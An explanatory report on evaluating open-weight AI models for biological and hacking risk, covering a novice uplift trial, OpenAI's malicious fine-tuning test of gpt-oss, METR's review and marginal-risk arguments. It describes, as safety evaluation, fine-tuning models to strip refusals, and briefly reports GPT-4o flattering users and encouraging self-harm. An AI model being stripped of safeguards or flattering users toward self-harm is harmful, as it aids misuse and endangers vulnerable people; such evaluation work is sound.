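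Ouagrham-Gormley argues that novices may also fail to recognise bad advice. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on the VCT but still got almost half the questions wrong. Three biologists at SecureBio spent about 22 hours talking with pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and were generally impressed. But one version misread a scientific paper and kept repeating a false conclusion that a novice would probably have believed, until the biologists pointed out the mistake.

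The DNA task in the trial shows how such mistakes can limit a model's usefulness. It required participants to choose exact sequences and matching materials, and the models often got these wrong. The AI group submitted its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

Some skills may be easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group's opinion of the models' helpfulness fell, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

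The results only partly support the view that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. More than half of the internet group managed it, so videos may pass on more practical know-how than sceptics such as Ouagrham-Gormley allow. However, the trial supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. The trial therefore did not test her argument about the knowledge that teams build up over years.

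The participants may also have used the models badly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though frontier models are good at judging photographs on the VCT. But people who used AI more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells. This suggests that more use alone does not help, although people who are struggling may ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. Hong and colleagues conclude that written tests may exaggerate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their trial may underestimate what more skilled users could achieve.

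Long procedures make all of these problems worse. Suppose an experiment has 20 steps, and a person has a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right:

- 0.90²⁰ = 0.12, or a 12 per cent chance of completing all 20
- 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or a 36 per cent chance if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time

Most of a model's users can therefore fail even when it gives good advice about most steps. By the same calculation, a small improvement in reliability could triple the success rate. In practice, people can repeat a failed step, as they could in the trial, but each repetition takes time and materials.

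### From the models of 2025 to those of 2026

The trial began with models such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. Since then the best VCT score has risen by about eight points, and models have probably improved more at some of the tasks that proved difficult. On SecureBio's ABC-Bench, which tests agents on computer-based biology tasks, GPT-5.5 outperformed the median human expert, as other frontier models had. Some of those tasks involve designing DNA sequences, so the mistakes that held back the AI group in 2025 may now be less common.

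Better models will not necessarily help with the rest of the work, such as noticing a problem or carrying out the advice by hand. Hong and colleagues suggest that augmented reality or interfaces that guide the user might help more than better text. They warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, particularly if someone connects a model to automated laboratory equipment.

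The trial's participants used models without classifiers, as someone running a private copy of an open-weight model would, so in that respect the trial is more relevant to open-weight models than to current closed ones. GLM-5.2 roughly matches GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model in the trial, so people can probably now download a model at least as capable as those the participants used. If so, the modest benefit in the trial is a reasonable first guess at how much such a model would help a novice, though the best open-weight models of late 2026 could help more.

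The result also applies only to novices. Hong and colleagues note that trained researchers have used AI to speed up their work, perhaps because they can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers. GPT-5.5 tended to give general advice but withhold practical details, and SecureBio thought this would probably make it less helpful to novices but might still help experienced people. The experts OpenAI consulted about ChatGPT agent expected much the same. However, the trial provides no estimate of how much trained people would gain.

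A new trial would have to be much larger to settle the question even for novices. If 6.6 per cent succeed without AI, a trial would need about 250 people in each group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2 per cent. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. A longer trial or easier tasks would let more people finish and so reduce the number needed, but an eight-week trial took six months to reach publication, and the leading models had changed by then.

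## OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test of gpt-oss

The tests described so far mostly examined open-weight models as their developers had released them. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further, so before publishing them, a developer also needs to know how dangerous that training could make the model. OpenAI tried to measure this in 2025, before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) introduced malicious fine-tuning (MFT), a test in which a developer further trains its own model towards dangerous ability and then measures the result. The researchers made two private copies of gpt-oss, one as capable as they could in biology and the other in hacking.

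The model comes in two sizes. OpenAI tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters.

### What a test of the released version misses

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but a determined attacker would modify it first.

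The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning (MFT), it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent. A developer who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model knew nothing useful about the subject.

Suppose $M$ is the released model, $s$ is its score on some test, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains every way an attacker with a given budget could alter it. The worst case is the highest score that any of those alterations can produce:

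$$s_{\text{worst}} = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; s(a(M))$$

Testing the released version gives $s(M)$, the score for an attacker who changes nothing. In MFT, the developer makes one serious attempt to alter the model and measures the resulting score. That score is a lower bound on the worst case, because an attacker might find a better method. How close it comes to the true maximum depends on the developer's effort. OpenAI trusts its result mainly because it used its most effective internal training methods, which few attackers could match.

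### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for training reasoning models and can collect specialised data. The attacker has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time, but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

This leaves out governments and companies that can build such a model themselves and so would gain little from downloading one. It also seems to leave out the novices that OpenAI's High threshold is about, since few of them could carry out the training, but a novice could download a model that someone else has altered. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open-weight models with the refusals removed.

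The boundary between altering a model and building one is less firm than it sounds. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the rental price of $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1:

- 2.1 million hours × $2 per hour = $4.2 million

The imagined attacker could therefore almost afford the chips for the whole training run, and a mid-seven-figure budget would cover them. The bigger obstacles would be expertise, data and the cost of the experiments that come before a successful run.

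OpenAI also left out better-funded groups that might make the model more dangerous by accident. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and then releases the new weights.

### How OpenAI altered the model

For the biology test, OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero without making it noticeably worse at general science questions. OpenAI then trained the model further on biology while it used a web browser, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biology tests when they could browse. Wallace and colleagues described the procedure only in general terms and did not release the altered models.

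Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser, so an attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget might get much of the benefit. The finding also suggests that more training of the kind OpenAI tried would not have raised the scores much.

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would do better if it answered each multiple-choice question many times and submitted its most common answer. This helps when a model's mistakes are random. For example, a model that gets a question with two options right 60 per cent of the time would be right about 65 per cent of the time if it took the majority answer from three independent attempts. Voting doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake in every attempt. It did not improve gpt-oss's scores in biology, which suggests that many of the model's mistakes came from missing or wrong knowledge.

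Malicious fine-tuning (MFT) made little difference to the model's hacking performance. The released model had never refused OpenAI's hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing seldom helped it solve a problem. The same test can therefore show a large gap between the released model and the worst case in one field and almost none in another.

### Four internal tests of biology

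OpenAI gave the altered model four of its own biology tests. The table compares the results with the scores of human experts.

| Test | What the model has to do | Human baseline | gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about how biological threats are made | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Choose answers that depend on practical experience or contacts in the field | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
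| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to correct an error in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (higher baseline) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in an unpublished laboratory procedure | 36.4% (strong individual) | Below the baseline |

A "strong individual" here is someone who scored at the 80th percentile of the experts tested. OpenAI calculates the consensus score by taking the experts' most common answer to each question and grading those answers as if they came from one person. The consensus score is usually higher than an individual's because people who don't know the answer tend to spread their guesses over several wrong options.

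For ProtocolQA, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions and tested 19 scientists who had doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. OpenAI describes the scientists' score of 54 per cent as the 80th percentile in its paper, but as the consensus in its model card.

On the original multiple-choice version, o3 nearly matched the experts, but it fell short of the median expert when the questions were rewritten to require written answers. The written version is a better test of troubleshooting because people in a laboratory don't get a list of possible answers.

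A model with web access could answer ProtocolQA questions without understanding the experiment, by finding the original public procedure and comparing it with the altered version in the question. OpenAI blocked the relevant websites and checked the browsing records for cheating, but a model might already have read the procedures during its original training.

### TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid that problem. The company asked PhD scientists to write out procedures that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure came from a publication, the scientist had to change several steps significantly. Each procedure lists every step, the equipment and the materials.

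The scientists then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question describes how the experiment would turn out if someone made a mistake in one of the steps, and the model has to identify the mistake in a short written answer. Many of the mistakes are in how a person carries out a step by hand, which written procedures often leave vague.

A baking version might use a baker's own unpublished recipe. The question would say that the loaf rose well and then collapsed in the oven, with large holes under the crust. The recipe gives a rising time, but the baker left the dough for twice as long. To answer, the model has to connect the collapse and the holes with dough that has risen too far, so finding a similar recipe would not be enough.

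The scientists submitted more than 100 procedures. After they checked one another's work, OpenAI kept 52, which gave 156 questions. For the comparison with people, OpenAI used one question from each procedure. Twelve other experts took part, all with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering and at least a year in a laboratory.

The 80th-percentile score was 36.4 per cent, or about 19 right answers out of 52. With only 12 people, that is roughly the third-best score. Even a strong expert missed nearly two thirds of the questions, probably because many concerned procedures the expert had never carried out. As with the Virology Capabilities Test, low scores do not mean that these scientists cannot fix their own experiments.

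A test with 52 questions also leaves a wide margin of error. For a score $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.364 \times 0.636}{52}} \approx 0.067$$

The 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points in either direction. Comparing people and models on the same questions removes some of this uncertainty, but the small number of experts adds more. A model that scores a few points below 36.4 per cent could easily be as good as the third-best expert at this kind of question.

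Like other written tests, TroubleshootingBench measures only part of troubleshooting, because an expert has already described the failure for the model.

### Results against o3

OpenAI compared the altered model with a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by evading its refusals. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three internal tests. OpenAI's model card instead puts o3 first on tacit knowledge. The paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so a one-point difference means very little.

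OpenAI had already decided that o3 was below High capability, so if gpt-oss remained weaker than o3 even after MFT, it should be below High as well. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews such tests, reached that conclusion.

But METR calls o3 close to the High threshold and points out that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. OpenAI's next step up in biology was ChatGPT agent, which it had treated as High less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

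Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss therefore depended on its weakness at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It already scored above the expert baseline on long-form questions about threats, and it did better than a strong individual expert on tacit knowledge. The two tests it failed are the closest to troubleshooting. If a later open-weight model passes both, its developer cannot make the same argument.

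SecureBio also tested the altered model on the four tests it later gave GPT-5.5. Because gpt-oss cannot read images, it took only the 101 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that do not need them. On average, the model did about as well as o3 on the four tests. SecureBio also gave it longer design tasks and had people question it. OpenAI reports that, overall, SecureBio found the model less reliable than o3 and its answers less thorough.

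### Results against other open-weight models

Wallace and colleagues also asked how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1-0528, a May 2025 update of R1, and with Moonshot's Kimi K2 and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in July 2025.

On SecureBio's tests, the altered gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio did not test the other two comparison models because they came out after it had finished its work. On OpenAI's tests, the altered gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek's model on ProtocolQA. On the long-form questions, its differences from all three comparison models were within the margin of error.

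The fairest comparison is between the released version of gpt-oss without browsing and other models that also had no browser. On most of the tests, at least one other open-weight model scored about as high. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological ability already available but would not significantly advance the frontier.

On TroubleshootingBench, however, both the released and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models. The lead was statistically significant but may have been small, and all the models scored below the expert baseline. Even so, gpt-oss was probably the most capable open-weight model in August 2025 on the test that best matches laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's overall conclusion combines this result with others on which gpt-oss had no clear lead.

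The timing of rival releases also affected the conclusion. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 when they appeared partway through the work. According to OpenAI, these two newer models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss did not improve significantly on them. If OpenAI had finished in June, it would have had a weaker case that gpt-oss added little. Because the marginal risk of a release depends on what other developers have already published, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could eventually bring open-weight models to High capability. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

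*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said in August 2025 that its results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. The 2026 conference version drops this statement and says the results led the researchers to believe that the new harm from the release is limited.

### Less biology in the training data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering some hazardous material out of its pretraining data and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked whether the cut had made a difference by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model from OpenAI.

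gpt-oss and o4-mini did about equally well on general science and mathematics tests, but o4-mini had learned from the full biology datasets. If halving those datasets had weakened gpt-oss in biology, it should have fallen behind o4-mini only in that subject. The researchers used the same training to stop both models from refusing, so that refusals would not distort the comparison. They found no visible disadvantage for gpt-oss.

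One interpretation is that half of a large dataset still contains most of the knowledge. A well-known fact may appear in thousands of documents, so a model that reads only half of them will still see it often. Halving the data would mainly affect facts that appear in very few documents, and tests that cover many topics may not detect this.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that the result could also be reassuring. If removing half the data did little to reduce the model's ability, an attacker who added similar data back might gain little. But they also say that further pretraining on the filtered documents could make the model more capable than their test showed. Both can be true if the hazardous material, which OpenAI removed completely, matters more than the ordinary biology, which it halved.

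Comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini cannot settle how training on less biology data affects a model, because OpenAI did not train two copies of the same model with different amounts of it. The two models may differ in other ways that happened to cancel out the effect. The comparison is evidence that a modest cut brings no easy benefit, but it provides little evidence about filtering that removes a whole subject.

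### Limits of the test

OpenAI did not apply MFT to the rival open-weight models or give them the tools that gpt-oss had. To estimate roughly what browsing might add to one of them, it also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that appears to be based on R1.

Comparing gpt-oss after MFT with rivals that did not receive it probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk. For example, if gpt-oss scored 60 after MFT and a rival scored 57 without it, gpt-oss would add nothing if the same training would have brought the rival to 61. The paper's scores for open-weight models that people could already download in 2025 also understate what those models could do in the worst case.

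Other limits could have caused the test to understate the worst case for gpt-oss itself. The biology training dataset was small and covered only some of the relevant skills, because experts have to prepare such material carefully. OpenAI also gave the model fairly simple tools. An attacker could combine it with other models or specialised software, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge might improve its performance.

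Most of the tests ask about ordinary laboratory work as a harmless stand-in for weapons work. This makes them safer to build and share, but their scores do not directly measure how much a model would help with a weapon. None of the tests measured uplift.

Test scores also leave out how easily people can run a model. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss-120b's weights in roughly half a byte each, so the model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. For Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, the same precision would require:

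- 1 trillion weights × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes
- 500 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 6.25, or 7 chips

Even if the two models are equally good at a task, many more people can run gpt-oss and train it further, so a release can add to the risk without setting a new record on any test. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of use as a factor they did not measure.

False answers would make gpt-oss less useful to an attacker. OpenAI reports that, without browsing, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8 per cent of the questions correctly and 78.2 per cent incorrectly on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and rarely declined to answer.

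The comparison models are old, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have released stronger ones since 2025. On GPQA's science questions, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1 per cent in OpenAI's tests, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent in CAISI's tests a year later. OpenAI's result doesn't show how capable GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 would become after the same training. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued at a similar pace.

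### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang for an outside review of its method. They read an early draft of the paper and a description of the training data, and could question the researchers for an hour. The draft reported results for o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the test on gpt-oss, taking the reviewers' comments into account.

The review was deliberately narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days. METR examined whether the method could show that an attacker might bring gpt-oss to High capability. It did not assess the model as a whole or say whether OpenAI should release it.

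METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, since it was the only one of the four biology tests on which o3 had not passed the experts. METR asked OpenAI to check that the test was reliable and to train the model on tasks more like it. The check was worthwhile, because an earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance. OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. The other urgent recommendations asked OpenAI to:

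- show how scores change when the model gets more computing time for each question
- state what it assumed about the attacker's money, skill and data
- separate the questions a model refused from those it could not answer
- give clear criteria for High capability

The external reviewers' comments also led OpenAI to add a test of whether models can find errors in procedures that are not online. This test appears to be TroubleshootingBench, one of the most useful parts of the study.

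METR and OpenAI count the adopted recommendations differently. METR says the model card indicates that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's own table add up to 8. The difference is most likely due to the request for clear criteria, which OpenAI lists as implemented and METR considers only partly addressed. In the model card, OpenAI counts all the reviewers' recommendations together and reports acting on 11 of 22, including 9 of the 12 urgent ones.

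That request is the most important point of disagreement. OpenAI has not published which scores would make a model High or why. It first told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, possible threats and available safeguards. When METR raised this again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning limits it had set before seeing the results. It did not share the limits, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

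Without the criteria, outsiders cannot check the conclusion that gpt-oss is below High. On the tacit-knowledge test, for example, gpt-oss passes if the threshold is 63 per cent and fails if it is 80. A company that keeps its thresholds private could also change them after an inconvenient result without outsiders knowing. METR has not accused OpenAI of doing so, but it would prefer developers to publish their thresholds in advance and keep them the same across models. Where new tests make this difficult, it suggests that developers share updated thresholds with the public or with reviewers before testing begins.

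OpenAI understandably needs to use some judgment, because tests become outdated and a single fixed score could force a decision that all the other evidence contradicts. But it could still publish its limits and explain any departure from them.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations that the reviewers made as a group. One was to remove ProtocolQA from the assessment because it covers troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that the assessment would otherwise have had a major gap. Another was to make wider use of a method in which the model produces several attempts and picks the best, but OpenAI expected little benefit.

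The third proposal was to measure how well an open-weight model could answer the questions that a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that this comparison would show little because its closed models already answer nearly all the harmless stand-in questions. That is true of the tests OpenAI used, but it is also a weakness in them. An attacker would turn to an open-weight model mainly for questions that closed models refuse, and most of OpenAI's tests contain hardly any of these.

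A nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its report to OpenAI for review and approval before publication. At the request of OpenAI, which considers its drafts confidential, METR removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper, in the passage about criteria for High. METR disclosed the edit and says that its conclusions did not change, but readers cannot find out what changed in the part of the paper that METR criticised most.

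### Later open-weight releases

OpenAI does not appear to have published another MFT test. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models, made from gpt-oss, that decide whether a text complies with a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents their performance and baseline safety evaluations, but OpenAI announced no new worst-case test with them.

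OpenAI would probably have learned little from repeating the test in this case. Both pairs of models share the same origin, and anyone who wanted a dangerous version could start from the original gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already tested. A new test would be much more important if OpenAI released an open-weight model with more knowledge or stronger reasoning. The OpenAI release list shows no open-weight language model between July and early November 2026, though the company launched several closed ones in that time.

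## What other developers test before releasing weights

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss remains an exception. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed for RAND how developers had evaluated 37 families of related open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 (the two sizes of gpt-oss, for example, are one family). They argue that most existing practices suit closed models and overlook the particular risks of open weights, and they propose alternatives called proportional evaluation. Only one of the 37 families fulfilled all four approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most fulfilled none.

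The exception may well be gpt-oss. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. But the four approaches may require more than that one test, so the match is uncertain. Stephen Casper also worked on the RAND review.

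A company with a low result in the review may have run tests it did not disclose, and outsiders can count only the disclosed ones. For example, Casper and colleagues found that model cards often leave out how much training data a developer filtered, which makes it hard to compare companies' precautions.

### Why open weights need their own tests

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

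Once people run their own copies, the developer also learns little about how they use the model and so has to rely more on tests before release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider the whole range of versions that others could produce from a model's weights. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, developed the framework together, and it appeared in November.

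Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups. Ordinary users don't modify the model themselves and rely on ready-made tools, while the best-resourced group has expertise, data and computing power comparable to a developer's. Ordinary users can also download models that more skilled people have altered, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

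For this reason, Tse and colleagues call a worst-case test with adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. They also cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous ability more when the model is larger. If that holds, refusal rates will become more misleading as open-weight models get larger.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It did so because of concerns about hacking rather than biology. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. During the delay, only selected security partners could use its most sensitive abilities.

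Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before Z.ai did (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Z.ai published the weights about two weeks later, as promised.

Even a short delay in releasing a model's weights can help protect against hacking, because defenders can use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers get a copy. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, although IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* notes that nobody has independently certified the company's results. Biology has no obvious equivalent, since developing a vaccine takes far longer than fixing a program. A two-week delay for a model with dangerous biological ability would mainly give the developer time to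 reconsider the release.

The delay could do little to make the safeguards last, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified or used the model after release. The delay also applied only to the larger version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights of the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3 Flash before those of the larger model.

The licence for the larger version requires some hosting companies above a certain revenue to pass a safety review by Z.ai. This gives Z.ai some influence over large hosts, but none over someone running a private copy.

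Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. In the company's own tests, the extra training raised the score on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write software exploits, from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public since June, so another organisation with similar methods and resources could have started from the same model, though few organisations have both. A test of the released version can therefore greatly understate what the model might do after further training.

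There is no sign of a similar jump in science. GLM-5.3 answered 91.7 per cent of GPQA's questions correctly, almost the same share as GLM-5.2, although scores this high leave little room to show an improvement.

### Who else has checked

Outside testers have examined several recent models, but not always in biology or before the weights came out.

| Model | Outside testers | When they tested | Subject |
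|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | SecureBio | Before release | Biology |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, SaferAI | After release | Biology and hacking, among others |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Before the weights came out | Hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Security partners chosen by Z.ai | Before the weights came out | Hacking |

Of these four, only gpt-oss is known to have had an outside biology test before anyone could download it. SecureBio also used a version that OpenAI had altered for the test, whereas CAISI left GLM-5.2's trained refusals intact. Tse and colleagues describe the staged access and safety evaluations for GLM-5.3, but they do not mention the fine-tuning test that they call necessary in their own framework.

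Moonshot had already set a date for publishing Kimi K3's weights when the two institutes reported their results. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max three days after Kimi K3 and said from the start that the model would be open-weight, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Committing this early makes it more embarrassing for a company to act on a bad test result.

@IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that the research firm RedMonk found the time between a model's announcement and the release of its weights has generally grown. Meta, for instance, published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. RedMonk also found that the reasons for the wait have shifted from safety reviews to commercial decisions, so a longer wait does not necessarily mean more testing.

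Tse and colleagues cite DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 as an example of good documentation. They also cite its warning that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get around a model's safeguards. But the journal version appeared eight months after the weights, so peer review could not have influenced the decision to release them.

Google and Meta relied on refusal rates for Gemma and Llama 3. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reported in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta later released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework, and that the framework did not commit Meta to publishing such assessments. They found that Mistral offered a framework for moderating what users send to its models, but no further testing of what the models could do.

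Those findings date from July 2025, and both companies may do more now. Mistral had reportedly just committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice, and Meta has since revised its framework.

Developers have no common standard for testing models or deciding whether to release their weights. As Özcan and colleagues point out, one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases a similar one after minimal evaluation. The second company's release affects how much the first can achieve by withholding its model.

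### Judging a release by what it adds

Developers often defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little to the risk from existing models and tools. Suppose a public open-weight model scores 50 on some test of dangerous ability, and a second company has finished a model that also scores 50. If the second company withholds its model, anyone who wants to misuse one can download the first. The public gains almost no protection, while researchers and businesses lose a model that might have suited them better.

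This argument is hard to answer for any single release. Open weights have real benefits, as Hugging Face found when it needed a model to investigate the attack on its servers. A rule that ignored existing models would make a careful company give up those benefits without making anyone much safer.

The argument works only if the existing model is equivalent to the new one. A closed model with the same score is not equivalent, because its developer can refuse requests and ban users. An open-weight model that needs several servers is also not equivalent to one that runs on a single chip. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available, so developers often claim a low marginal risk without measuring it.

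A release can also add risk that test scores don't measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. A release could therefore make a closed model less secure even if the open-weight model scores no higher than its rivals.

### Five small steps

A larger problem appears when many developers use the same argument in turn. In a hypothetical example, the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test, and experts agree that a score of 50 would be dangerous. Five developers then release models one after another, each scoring 3 points higher than the last.

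| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | – | – |
| First | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Third | 49 | 3 | 9 |
| Fourth | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| Fifth | 55 | 3 | 15 |

Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only 3 points. Yet together they have moved the open frontier from 40 to 55 and past the threshold. If $s_0$ is the starting score and $s_k$ is the score of release $k$, the small gains add up to the whole distance:

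$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}(s_k - s_{k-1}) = s_5 - s_0 = 55 - 40 = 15$$

The fourth developer's model crosses the threshold, but its release looks no different from the previous three. The fifth developer can justify its release more easily because a model above the threshold is already public. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the baseline for the next comparison can only rise.

Statistical uncertainty makes the problem worse. Suppose the test has 156 questions, as TroubleshootingBench does. If each question counts as independent evidence, the standard error of the difference between models scoring 40 and 55 per cent is:

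$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.45}{156}} \approx 0.056$$

The 95 per cent margin of error is therefore about 11 points, and almost the same for two neighbouring models in the series. Each developer's 3-point lead over the previous model would fall within that margin, so the developer could report no significant difference. The 15-point rise over the whole series would be clearly significant, but no developer would have a reason to calculate it. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals on long-form biology questions also found differences within the margin of error.

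The example is plausible. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose by about 0.7 points a month between o3 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, a 15-point gain would take nearly two years, and developers released many more than five open-weight reasoning models over a similar period.

Wallace and colleagues gave this warning themselves when they argued that gpt-oss added little. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound across releases that each look acceptable.

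A defender of marginal risk could reply that if a rival is going to release an equal model two months later, the fourth developer would achieve only a two-month delay by holding back. That is a fair estimate of what one company can do alone. But the rival may be using the same reasoning, and if both held back, the frontier would stay below 50 for longer.

### Fixed thresholds and shared baselines

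One remedy is an absolute threshold, which does not depend on what other companies have published. In the example, a limit of 50 would stop the fourth release even though it adds only 3 points. Tse and colleagues would set a lower limit for open-weight models than for closed ones, because more people can alter an open-weight model and no provider controls how it is used. If the limit were 50 for closed models, it might be 45 for open-weight ones, which would stop the second release.

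An absolute threshold is most useful before anyone has crossed it. Once one developer publishes a model above the threshold, others who keep to it lose customers while protecting few people. A threshold therefore works much better if all the leading developers share it. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI considers shared, standardised thresholds urgently needed, but according to Tse and colleagues, nobody has yet worked out thresholds specific to open-weight models.

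Their own framework sorts models into three zones. The developer may fully release the weights of a green-zone model if the risk remains acceptable even after someone maliciously alters the model. The developer restricts the release of a yellow-zone model, for example by giving vetted researchers access first, and suspends the release of a red-zone model.

The framework places a model by judging four things together: where people will run it, who might misuse it, how capable it could become, and how well society could cope with the harm. All four matter, but outsiders would find this judgment as hard to check as the "holistic process" that OpenAI described to METR. Tse and colleagues also say that developers should periodically review whether trends in ability have changed where the threshold should be. Raising the threshold is sensible if society has become better protected. But if a company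 raises it mainly because models have improved, it offers no more protection than a comparison with the latest release.

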